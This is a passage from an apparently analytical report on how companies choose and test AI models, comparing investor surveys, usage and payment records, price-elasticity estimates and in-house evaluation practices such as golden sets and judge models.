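The 11% is harder to interpret when companies add suppliers. Suppose the insurer keeps OpenAI for its staff chatbot but moves its claims letters, which make up most of its bill, to Claude. Its chief engineer might reasonably answer that it hasn't changed supplier, because it still buys from OpenAI. Between Menlo's 2024 and July 2025 surveys, OpenAI's share fell from 34% to 25% and Anthropic's rose from 24% to 32%. Differences between the two samples may explain part of this shift. The rest probably came largely from new buyers or from companies that moved work between suppliers they already had.

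Changing the model is also more common than changing the supplier. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October 2026 survey said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past 12 months. The effort of replacing a model is one reason companies stay with a supplier.

### Why two investors find different leaders

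In January 2026 a16z reported that 78% of the companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Seven weeks earlier, Menlo had estimated that Anthropic received 40% of company spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27%. Menlo had surveyed 495 US decision-makers from 7 to 25 November 2025. Both results can be true because a16z measured how many companies used each provider and Menlo measured spending, although it looks suspicious that each investor found a company it had invested in ahead.

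If eight of ten companies each spend $1 million on supplier X, and four of the ten each spend $3 million on supplier Y, X leads in adoption by 80% to 40%. But Y receives $12 million of the $20 million spent, or 60%. Investors in X and Y could each truthfully publish figures showing their own supplier ahead.

Actual AI spending is similarly uneven, with a small group of heavy users driving up the total. The average company in Menlo's 2026 survey spent about 2.5 times its planned AI budget, while the median company spent about 1.2 times, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

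a16z found OpenAI ahead on spending too, with about 56%, so adoption and spending aren't the whole explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the executives a16z surveyed expected OpenAI to take 53% of their model spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

Which companies a pollster surveys can produce that result. Suppose six of the ten companies buy only X, two buy both and two buy only Y. If a pollster leaves out the two that buy only Y, X gets $8 million of the remaining $14 million, or 57%. Something similar happened in the real surveys. Wang and colleagues left out startups that make AI coding tools, which are heavy users of Claude, and warn that market shares among startups may look very different. Menlo included applications built by startups and gave more weight to larger ones.

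The averaging method also matters. A pollster could ask each of the ten companies how it divides its spending and then average the answers. Six would give X 100%, two 25% and two nothing, so X's average share would be 65%. Adding up the dollars instead gives X 40%. Wang and colleagues don't explain in their article which method produced the 56%.

Menlo's figures also need care because they cover only models that companies use through an API, so ChatGPT Enterprise seats don't count towards OpenAI's share. Rather than using invoices, Menlo asked respondents what proportion of their AI work used each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications, and compared the results with published financial figures. In July 2025 it had used much the same method, without the financial comparison, and labelled the result "not spend". Usage and spending can differ widely. Menlo Ventures'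 *2026* (2026), the next annual report, puts open-weight models at 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

The definition of the market also changes between editions. Menlo put company spending on generative AI in 2024 at $13.8 billion in that year's report, $11.5 billion in the next and $8.5 billion in the 2026 report. It attributed the first reduction to no longer counting inference, the cost of running models. The 2026 report includes only what Menlo calls deployment spending.

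Surveys by firms with no known stake in either company help separate the measures. Enterprise Technology Research, which surveys technology buyers, asked about 500 respondents which models their companies used and planned to keep using. *The Wall Street Journal* published the results, and SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* (2026) summarises them. VentureBeat asked companies with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used to build and coordinate agents, and Marshall (2026) reports the August answers in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

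| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | Estimated share of API spending | 27% | 40% | Menlo owns part of Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Companies using the supplier in production | 78% | 44% | a16z owns part of OpenAI |
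| SaaStr, March 2026 | About 500 | Companies using the models and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | None known |
| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 500 managers at companies with 5,000 or more employees | Companies that have approved or use ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude | 44% | 20% | Later polled for Menlo |
| Marshall, August 2026 | 162 companies with 100 or more employees | Main platform for agents | 33% | 11% | None known |
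| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | About 400 US decision-makers | Estimated share of API spending | 31% | 55% | Menlo owns part of Anthropic |

The surveys without a known stake also put OpenAI ahead on number of customers, as a16z does, although the size of its lead varies a lot. Of the surveys in the table, only Menlo's measure spending, and they put Anthropic ahead. Morning Consult did the fieldwork for Menlo's 2026 report between 8 and 26 September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) in China's *National Business Daily*. So within about two months, the same pollster supplied the data for one survey in which few large companies had approved Claude and another in which Anthropic took most of the API spending. The two surveys used different questions and samples, which seems to matter more than who asked.

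Even so, Menlo's roughly 400 respondents control only a little more than $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of the $176.8 billion that Menlo estimates for the whole market. The rest of the estimate depends on its model of the market. Payment and usage records offer a separate check.

Neither investor seems to hide bad news. Menlo already owned part of Anthropic in 2024, when it published figures that put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 34% to 24%. In January 2026, a16z reported that Anthropic had gained more customers since May 2025 than any other leading developer. Their investments are more likely to affect which measure they put in the headline and which companies they count as the market. A buyer who reads only the headlines could draw opposite conclusions from the two reports.

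### Answers and decisions

None of these surveys is a random sample of companies that buy AI. An outside firm picked the executives for a16z's January 2026 survey from its own database, and a16z warns that they may over-represent companies that are further ahead with AI. VentureBeat's respondents choose to take part. In its survey, Microsoft had the leading agent platform in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't rebuild their software that quickly, and Marshall notes that the sample had changed each time. Another VentureBeat survey in September found that 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production and 41% used OpenAI.

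A larger sample doesn't solve this. Morning Consult reports a four-point margin of error for its 500 managers at the largest companies, but that covers only random sampling error, not the ways its panel may differ from other managers. It also recruited managers who influence business decisions in general, so many may never have helped choose an AI model.

Respondents may not know what their companies use. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of the companies that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Morning Consult found that 72% of companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees used ChatGPT Enterprise, but only 44% of larger ones did. It suggests that heavier compliance review slows the largest companies down. The gap may also arise because managers at larger companies are less likely to know what other departments have bought.

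People who answer surveys about AI purchases may not have made the decision themselves. Of the 169 people in VentureBeat's August survey, 83 described themselves as the final decision-maker for AI purchases and 55 as someone who recommends or influences them. The other 31 were neither. Gartner found that chief executives sometimes overrule the buying team, and in those cases the executive and the engineers could give quite different reasons for the same purchase.

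Even the person who made the decision usually reports the reasons months later. A manager can more comfortably tell a board that a model was chosen for accuracy or security than admit that the team ran out of time to test, or chose it because a competitor had. Yen's respondents did admit to the lack of time, but in a survey about obstacles rather than criteria, so the wording of a question probably affects how frank people are.

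None of these surveys compared executives' answers with their companies' own records of the purchase. The insurer's record would include the shortlist, the adjusters' grades, the security team's objections and the prices quoted. It might show that the security team rejected two of five models before any adjuster saw a draft, and that the company then chose the cheapest of the remaining three. The claims manager could still sincerely tell a pollster that the company had chosen on accuracy.

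## What usage and spending records show

Usage logs and card payments record what companies use and buy as it happens, so they don't depend on people's memories or survey answers. They rarely show why a company chose a model, and each set of records covers only the customers of whoever keeps it.

Demirer and colleagues had Microsoft's daily records of which models each firm used on Azure. They also collected the usage and price figures that the aggregator OpenRouter publishes for nearly every model sold through an API. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports a sample of more than 70,000 US businesses.

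| Records | What they count | What they leave out | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, July 2023 to June 2025 | Tokens per firm and model | Firms on other clouds, and whatever Azure's customers buy elsewhere, including all Claude and Gemini models | Companies look more attached to one model than they are |
| OpenRouter, 2024 to 2026 | Tokens per model, at list prices | Large companies with negotiated contracts, staff subscriptions, self-hosted models | Buyers look quicker to switch than most companies |
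| Company cards and bills, to October 2026 | Which suppliers a business pays, and how much | Businesses outside the US or with other payment providers, and AI bundled with other software | AI use looks more common than it is, and Google's share smaller |

### One model does most of the work

More than 75% of the firms buying models on Azure used only one in a given month in mid-2023, compared with slightly more than half in mid-2025. Most firms that used two or more sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them, although a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms use extra models to experiment, and seldom to match each task with the model that does it best. Their 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses OpenRouter data, so the 2025 working paper remains the source for the Azure finding.

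In a16z's January 2026 survey, however, 81% of large companies used three or more model families. Both results can be true. Suppose the insurer sends 95 million tokens a month to one GPT model on Azure for its claims letters, and 5 million to a smaller GPT model that an engineer is testing. Its programmers use Claude, which it buys from Anthropic, and another team is testing Gemini on Google Cloud. The insurer's chief information officer can truthfully say that it uses three families, while Azure's records show 95% of its tokens going to one model.

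The survey also covered only very large companies, took place about half a year after the Azure records end, and counted models in testing. One difference works in the opposite direction, because a firm that uses two sizes of GPT has two models in Azure's records but only one family in the survey. The Azure figures are good evidence that firms rarely spread their work evenly over the models on one platform, but poor evidence of how large companies divide their work between rival suppliers.

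### The leader changes every few months

The most-used model on OpenRouter typically keeps first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all use that month, up from about 30% in September. None of them was available in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI were each the leading supplier at some point during the year.

Some of these rises are weak evidence of quality. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week of its launch in August 2025, when xAI was subsidising its price and the coding app Roo Code offered it free.

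Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast AI models lose revenue share. They followed 62 model versions that ranked in the top tenth of those on sale when they launched, starting from each version's share of OpenRouter's revenue four weeks after launch. The median version lost half of that starting share in the next 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20. After a year, it had about 4% of its starting share left.

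The platform's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less in dollars. Existing customers were replacing versions they already used, so the shift to newer models did not come only from new customers. Zhang and colleagues looked at 277 applications that use OpenRouter and found that a leading version's share of an application's tokens fell by about 5% a week.

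Studies disagree about whether new models take usage from rival developers. Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after several launches. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes more generally that new models rarely take demand from other developers. Zhang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that newer versions from rivals take about four-fifths of the share that a leading version loses.

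Much of this disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Demirer and colleagues looked at tokens, and in a fast-growing market a supplier's token use can hold steady while its share falls. If total use doubles from 100 to 200 and the supplier stays at 50, its share drops from 50% to 25%. Customers also move slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the response to a new model arrives within three weeks, so a 20-day window misses most of it.

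The four-fifths figure is much less certain than the decline. It comes from a demand model that assumes customers who leave a version switch to the alternatives in proportion to their popularity. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a developer's own versions to be closer substitutes for each other, the portion going to the developer's own newer models rose from about a tenth to about a third, though rivals still took more. They couldn't check the result against periods without new rivals, because comparable rivals appear more than once every two weeks. In the few months without one, versions lost share almost as fast as in other months.

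How quickly a leading version loses share also depends on the work. In programming, which makes up about half of OpenRouter's traffic, it loses half its share in nine weeks. The same decline takes 19 weeks in finance, 22 in legal work and 29 in role-play, and there is no measurable decline in translation. An insurer's claims letters are closer to finance and legal work than to programming, so the platform's average probably overstates how quickly an insurer would want to switch models.

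Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's internal records in *State of AI* and found that about 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. The figure was similar for those who started on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and much lower for later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job. But the records would look the same if those users had built too much around the model to leave.

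Companies eventually have to replace a model because its supplier retires it. Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish for 141 versions, and found a median life of 16 months. Suppliers usually announce the retirement about 11 months after release, when the version has 2.5% of its peak share. A company that chose the most popular model last year is therefore likely to be using an unpopular one now, and may have to replace it within months.

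### Cheaper models with the same scores

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, allowing for other differences such as how much text each can take in. They estimated that tokens from an open-weight model cost about 14 cents for every dollar charged for an otherwise similar closed model with the same score. Their other estimates put the discount between 85% and 91%.

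Closed models kept most of the traffic despite the discount on open-weight models, even though changing models on the platform takes almost no work. Estimates of the open-weight share vary. Demirer and colleagues' introduction puts it consistently below 30% of tokens, but their weekly figures are 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% in December. Aubakirova and colleagues found about a third in late 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites an estimate of about 20% for May to September.

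The discount per token overstates the saving per finished job when the cheaper model uses far more tokens. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so its tokens were 40–50% cheaper. Taboga reports that running the whole Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only 29%. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median.

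Buyers have also spent much of their savings from falling prices on better models. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed at about $1 per million input tokens through 2025. Over that year, the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The journal version, in a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, interprets this as firms buying better AI as well as cheaper AI.

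In December 2025, 90% of those tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the top score was above 0.7. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. This fits what executives told a16z and suggests these customers act on price when a modest score is enough.

Companies have to change models to get the savings, though. Zhang and colleagues found that closed models changed their list price in only 4.8% of months. Nearly all the fall in prices came from new models that offered more for the money. An insurer that keeps the version it tested will probably go on paying the price it started with.

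### How strongly buyers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one, because the extra sales outweigh the lower price, and reduces revenue if it is below one. Published estimates for AI models range from 0.05, meaning buyers barely respond to price, to about 2, meaning they respond strongly.

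The lowest estimate of price elasticity, 0.05 to 0.07, comes from Aubakirova and colleagues at OpenRouter and a16z. They fitted a line to each model's average cost per token and total use, and found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. They conclude that closed suppliers keep their pricing power for critical work.

This method can't support that conclusion, because expensive models are usually better. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost $0.05. Claude cost about 38 times as much, and customers used it about 9,000 times as much. This doesn't mean Qwen's developer could win customers by raising its price. Higher quality increases both price and use, which hides most of whatever effect price has. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't try to establish cause and effect.

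Demirer and colleagues got round this by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. The files are identical and only the prices and service differ, so the quality of the model can't explain why customers prefer one host to another. They made the comparison in steps, each with 32,539 daily observations:

- When they compared all models and allowed only for the date and for the hosts' speed and capacity, the elasticity was 0.55.
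- When they compared hosts of the same model, it rose to 1.08.
- When they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's daily ups and downs, it was 1.11.

At a price elasticity of 1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. The jump in estimated elasticity from 0.55 to 1.08 shows how much unmeasured quality distorts a comparison across models.

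The estimate leaves out Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's models, because only open-weight models have enough price differences between hosts. Part of the measured response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheap hosts when customers let it choose. The estimate also measures how readily customers change hosts while keeping the same model, which should be easier than changing models. An insurer choosing between Claude and GPT would probably respond less to price.

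Zhang and colleagues estimated how price affects the choice between models. They compared versions from the same developer, allowing for capability and speed, and got a price coefficient of 0.69. For a version with a small share, this means that a 1% higher price goes with about 0.69% less demand. They think this estimate is too low because some quality remains unmeasured. The response to price changes on versions already on sale implied an estimate of 0.87, with a wide margin of error. They also worked backwards from suppliers' profit margins, assuming that suppliers set prices to maximise profit, and got 1.39 to 1.87.

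Demirer and colleagues' comparison within a model is the strongest evidence on whether price affects demand, because it holds the model fixed. The flat line provides almost no evidence on that question. For the choice between models, the best guide is Zhang and colleagues' range of 0.69 to about 2. Buyers on OpenRouter respond to price about as much as buyers of many ordinary products do, yet most of their tokens in 2025 went to models with far cheaper rivals.

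### What the extra money could be paying for

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The index may miss real differences in ability, or customers may, rightly or wrongly, rate open-weight models lower on reputation, privacy or support.

The simplest explanation is that models differ in quality in ways benchmarks don't measure, which fits the reasons for distrusting benchmarks. Taboga explains that a developer could match a stronger model's scores by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. The copy may do well on short tests but struggle on long jobs, because it has learned the stronger model's answers without learning how to recover from mistakes. If a copy has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of going wrong somewhere in a 50-step job. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI and two other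 Chinese developers of large-scale copying from Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train Kimi K3.

Reliability and speed could account for some of the premium too. Kimi K3 wrote about 33 tokens a second and GPT-5.6 Sol about 69. Among hosts of the same open-weight model, 14% took more than five times as long as the fastest to begin an answer. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts that wrote faster charged more, but found no clear link between price and a host's other qualities.

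Banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling, a right to audit and somebody to hold liable, as Taboga points out, and a downloaded model comes with none of these. Such legal protections can't explain much of the premium on OpenRouter, where customers pay list prices without a negotiated contract, but they may explain far more of the premium an insurer pays.

Companies may also pay more for a well-known developer's name. Zhang and colleagues compared open-weight and closed models from the same developer, so differences in name could not affect the result. At equal price and capability, they found no clear preference for either kind. That is consistent with a premium for the name, but few developers sell both kinds, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable preference for one of them.

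Nobody can separate these explanations with the existing records, because closed-model suppliers with famous names usually also have lawyers, support staff, data centres and whatever quality the benchmarks miss. A premium for a carefully tested model would therefore look the same in the records as a premium for a famous one. The clearest test would be to sell the same model with and without one of these advantages and compare what customers pay. Claude comes close to such a test because several clouds sell it, but they all charge nearly the same price.

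### OpenRouter and company cards in 2026

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64% of tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, 62% in January 2026 and 23% in the week of 20 July 2026. Their use still nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but use of all other models grew about sixteenfold.

The other 77% includes rivals' open-weight models, closed models from smaller developers, and the four labs' own open-weight models. The four labs' closed models probably took more than 23% of spending, because closed models tend to cost more. Taboga cites an estimate that in 2025 closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, a ratio of about eight. If that ratio still held and everything else cost the lower price, the four labs' closed models would have taken about 70% of spending. Even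 so, the shift is large enough to show that buyers, at least on this platform, no longer ignore cheap models, so there is no longer a puzzle to explain. Taboga mentions that one startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, only 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms that offer many suppliers' models, up from 4.5% in January. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI customer. Of these businesses, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI and 96.4% paid at least one of the two, so about 83% paid both.

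Spending is just as uneven across businesses generally. The top 1% spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical company, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). A small group of heavy users can therefore greatly change OpenRouter's token shares while most companies' purchases stay the same.

The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. In June the figures were 42.4% and 39.5%, though a change in method probably explains part of the rise. By contrast, the surveys by firms with no known stake in either company found that OpenAI had more customers.

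The most likely reason is which companies use Ramp. *What drives AI adoption?*, by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, breaks the figures down by type of company. Anthropic led by 66% to 59% among companies with venture capital, and also led in information, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. Kharazian expects the other sectors to follow the early adopters.

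Ramp's customers seem more likely to use AI than the average US business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 46.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in January. Ramp's data also misses AI that comes with other software. Only 4.7% of its customers paid Google for AI in February, but Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* notes that Gemini comes with Google's office programs, which many businesses already have.

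Cheaper models have begun to affect what businesses spend. In October, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) named them as a force pushing AI spending down. Spending still rose by 1.65% that month to a new peak, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported in November. A large insurer may well behave differently from the businesses in any of these records. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model thoroughly and built it into their systems to move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

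## How companies test models themselves

Buyers told a16z that it is hard to pick a model without trying it. Surveys of executives include little about how companies run these trials, and usage records don't cover them. The best evidence comes from researchers' interviews with the engineers.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in several steps using software tools. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six in a final pilot. They also ran a survey and analysed the 86 of 306 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages are based on about 30 answers.

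### Start with the strongest model

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models. Ten named Claude or an OpenAI model that was among the best available at the time. Engineers generally tried the strongest models they could get and kept whichever did best on their own task. The three teams with open-weight models chose them for reasons such as a rule against sharing sensitive data or a workload too large to run affordably on a closed model.

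The teams said they could afford expensive models because they cost very little to run compared with the wages of the nurses or senior engineers they helped. The same reasoning could change the insurer's choice between a model that costs 4 cents a letter and one that costs 20. If an adjuster costs $40 an hour, the 16-cent difference equals the cost of about 14 seconds of the adjuster's time, so the 20-cent model is the better buy if its drafts take 15 seconds less to check. Once nobody checks each letter, that saving disappears and price matters more.

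Half of the 20 teams combined several models. Some sent simple steps to a smaller model to save money, and others kept an old model running because a newer one broke their workflow.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring the live system, and A/B tests, in which some users get one version and the rest get another. Of the other five, one built its set from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

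Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a judge model (an AI model that grades other models' output) and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also had people review some of the output.

Teams gave practical reasons for not having a benchmark set. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A team that automates insurance work found out about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

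Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through professional networks and included only systems that had reached users or a pilot. Their results therefore describe teams whose systems got that far, and teams that failed may have tested in the same way.

Some of these trials are very small. For *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), a team had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each summarise the same 10 applications. Three reviewers chose the summary they preferred from each pair without knowing which model wrote it. GPT-4o won eight of the 10 pairs and 21 of the 30 votes. The team then used it for every task in its system, although the test covered only summaries. The summaries reviewers preferred may also not have been the ones with fewer mistakes.

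### Ten ways to check an AI product

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees build products on AI models, mostly ones that others trained, and work for employers ranging from firms with fewer than five people to large corporations. The researchers grouped their accounts into ten practices.

| Practice | Example | Interviewees, out of 19 |
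|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying requests and judging the answers by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down, or watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Lawyers checking legal accuracy | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard metrics or a judge model | 13 |
| Turning impressions into criteria | Defining "useful" as saving money or improving quality | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking one number that managers can follow | 14 |
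| Making tests reusable | A test platform that later projects can share | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to measure | A workshop for designers, managers and engineers | 13 |
| Documenting the method | A shared library of requests and approved answers | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Asking for time and money to test | 10 |

A vibe check can be methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same request for different characters, checked whether each answer sounded like the character, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another interviewee used informal checks to decide what to look for, then generated answers from several models and had users rate them.

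Some interviewees consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of models, as a16z's executives did. None ran a large public benchmark suite on a live product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for their purposes. An interviewee who works on legal research pointed out that simple user ratings are limited too, because an answer can be wrong in several specific ways and the team can't tell which from a thumbs-down.

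Only six of the 19 mentioned documenting their methods. If the insurer's engineers keep no record of how they chose a model, they will have nothing to compare its replacement with.

### Building a golden set

Some of the teams Pan and colleagues studied, in fields as different as human resources and data analysis, had developed similar procedures. They wrote a golden set of questions with approved answers, recorded how people used the live system, and had experts help expand the set. Two companies have published more detailed accounts that would help an insurer do the same.

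The team should first decide which mistakes matter most. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model that cuts false alarms from a scanner for passwords and keys accidentally left in code. Missing a real key is worse than raising a false alarm, so GitHub looked for the biggest drop in false alarms but rejected any version whose recall, the share of real keys it still caught, fell below a set limit. It also set limits for speed, cost and reliability. The insurer could look for the model whose drafts need the fewest corrections, and reject any that wrongly refuses more than a set share of valid claims.

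Next, the team collects cases that resemble the real work, including messy ones. GitHub found that clean examples hid failures, because real code often contains several strings that look like passwords and the model may assess the wrong one. Old records can also be misleading. A programmer may dismiss an alert about an exposed key because the key has already been replaced, not because the alert was false, and a claims letter that drew no complaint may still have been wrong.

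Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes how the e-commerce company tests Sidekick, an assistant for merchants. Shopify stopped using hand-picked golden sets and now samples real conversations. At least three product experts grade each one on several criteria, and Shopify measures how well they agree with statistics that include Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

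Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose two adjusters each approve 80% of the draft letters and agree on 90% of all the letters. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or 0.69. Shopify's experts also had a kappa of 0.69 with one another, and the company treats that as the most it can expect from a judge model.

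Shopify's judge model started with a kappa of 0.02, and rewriting its instructions raised that to 0.61. In the adjusters' case, a judge with a kappa of 0.02 would agree with an adjuster on 69% of letters, when chance would give 68%. A manager who didn't know the chance rate might find 69% acceptable.

The team then runs each candidate model on the same cases. GitHub changed one major thing at a time and recorded the versions of the model, the instructions and the data for every run. Shopify had a model play the merchant and talk to each candidate system, pursuing goals taken from real conversations. Shopify then kept the system that did best.

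Judge models reduce the grading people have to do, but they have their own biases and need checking. Two teams that Pan and colleagues studied had the judge rate its confidence in each answer. Experts then reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others. GitHub also has people review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

After release, corrections from users can become new test cases. At the insurer, each letter that an adjuster rewrites could join the golden set once a senior colleague approves the new wording. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes a rule that every update must pass tests before engineers can add it to the product. If the insurer adopted this rule for new models too, it would check an upgrade's quality almost as thoroughly as it checked the original model's.

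Live tests usually come last because they take up real users' time and most of them don't lead to a better product. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests lead the company to release an improvement, according to its *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. Spotify now uses judge models to decide which ideas to test on listeners.

### How testing changed Intercom's choice

A company's own tests can lead it to switch suppliers. Intercom, which sells customer service software, originally ran its chatbot, Fin, on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Intercom had moved Fin to Claude after what it called a "Torture Test", and that no specific problem with OpenAI's model had prompted the change. Intercom's *Fin 2* lists some of the company's criteria: accuracy, customer satisfaction, human grading and the resolution rate, the share of customers' questions that the bot settles.

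Intercom still used OpenAI for other work. According to OpenAI, Intercom tested each new model on transcripts of real support conversations, including refunds that take several steps, then compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction in live A/B tests. Anthropic also describes Intercom's testing in a customer story, and each supplier presents the tests as a recommendation for its own model. Both may be right, since their models did different jobs.

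Intercom later moved some work away from both. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom had spent $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarising task, and saved almost all of that by switching to a small open-weight Qwen model that it trained further. Intercom then built its own model for Fin, called Fin Apex 1.0. The model resolved 73.1% of conversations, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Franzen's report. Those figures come from Intercom, which sells the model.

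Few insurers have Intercom's machine learning staff or its millions of conversations to test on, and most companies test new models more slowly. Luque Pérez and Deutsch recall in *How we built Parloa's model evaluation system* that Parloa, which sells customer service agents, used to need weeks to set up each comparison and then found the results hard to reproduce. The leading model on OpenRouter changes every few months, so a company that tests this slowly may skip several generations of models or adopt a new one with hardly any testing.

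### A bad score with no obvious remedy

Intercom's chief AI officer told the podcast that Fin's resolution rate had risen from 30% to nearly 70%, mostly because of the software around the model. By comparison, only 3.5 points separated the three models in Intercom's later test. The software's influence also makes trials harder to interpret, because a poor result may have little to do with the model.

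Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One cause is that people react to the whole answer. One team accepted a tester's complaint that its chatbot seemed patronising but didn't know whether to change the bot's instructions, persona or reply length. The other cause is that many parts of the system affect the result. One interviewee's team measured groundedness, meaning how well the company's documents support an answer. When the interviewee asked whether the team would withdraw the product if the score was bad, nobody answered.

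Suppose 8% of the insurer's draft letters cite an exclusion that isn't in the policy. The model may have invented it, or the search tool may have given the model an outdated policy. The engineers could find out by adding the correct policy to each request by hand and rerunning the same cases. If the errors disappear, paying more for a better model won't fix the problem. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time for this reason, and GitHub works this way.

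### Stopgap or sound method?

Researchers disagree about whether companies will outgrow informal testing. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) treats it mainly as a burden. The researchers interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and surveyed its staff, of whom 332 replied and 182 answered the questions about language models. Manual effort was a problem for 76.6%. (Van der Maden and colleagues mistakenly cite this as the share of teams' effort that goes into manual testing.) About half had used judge models, but only a third had set clear scoring rules, so some judges were probably grading without them. Some interviewees called the judges "flaky".

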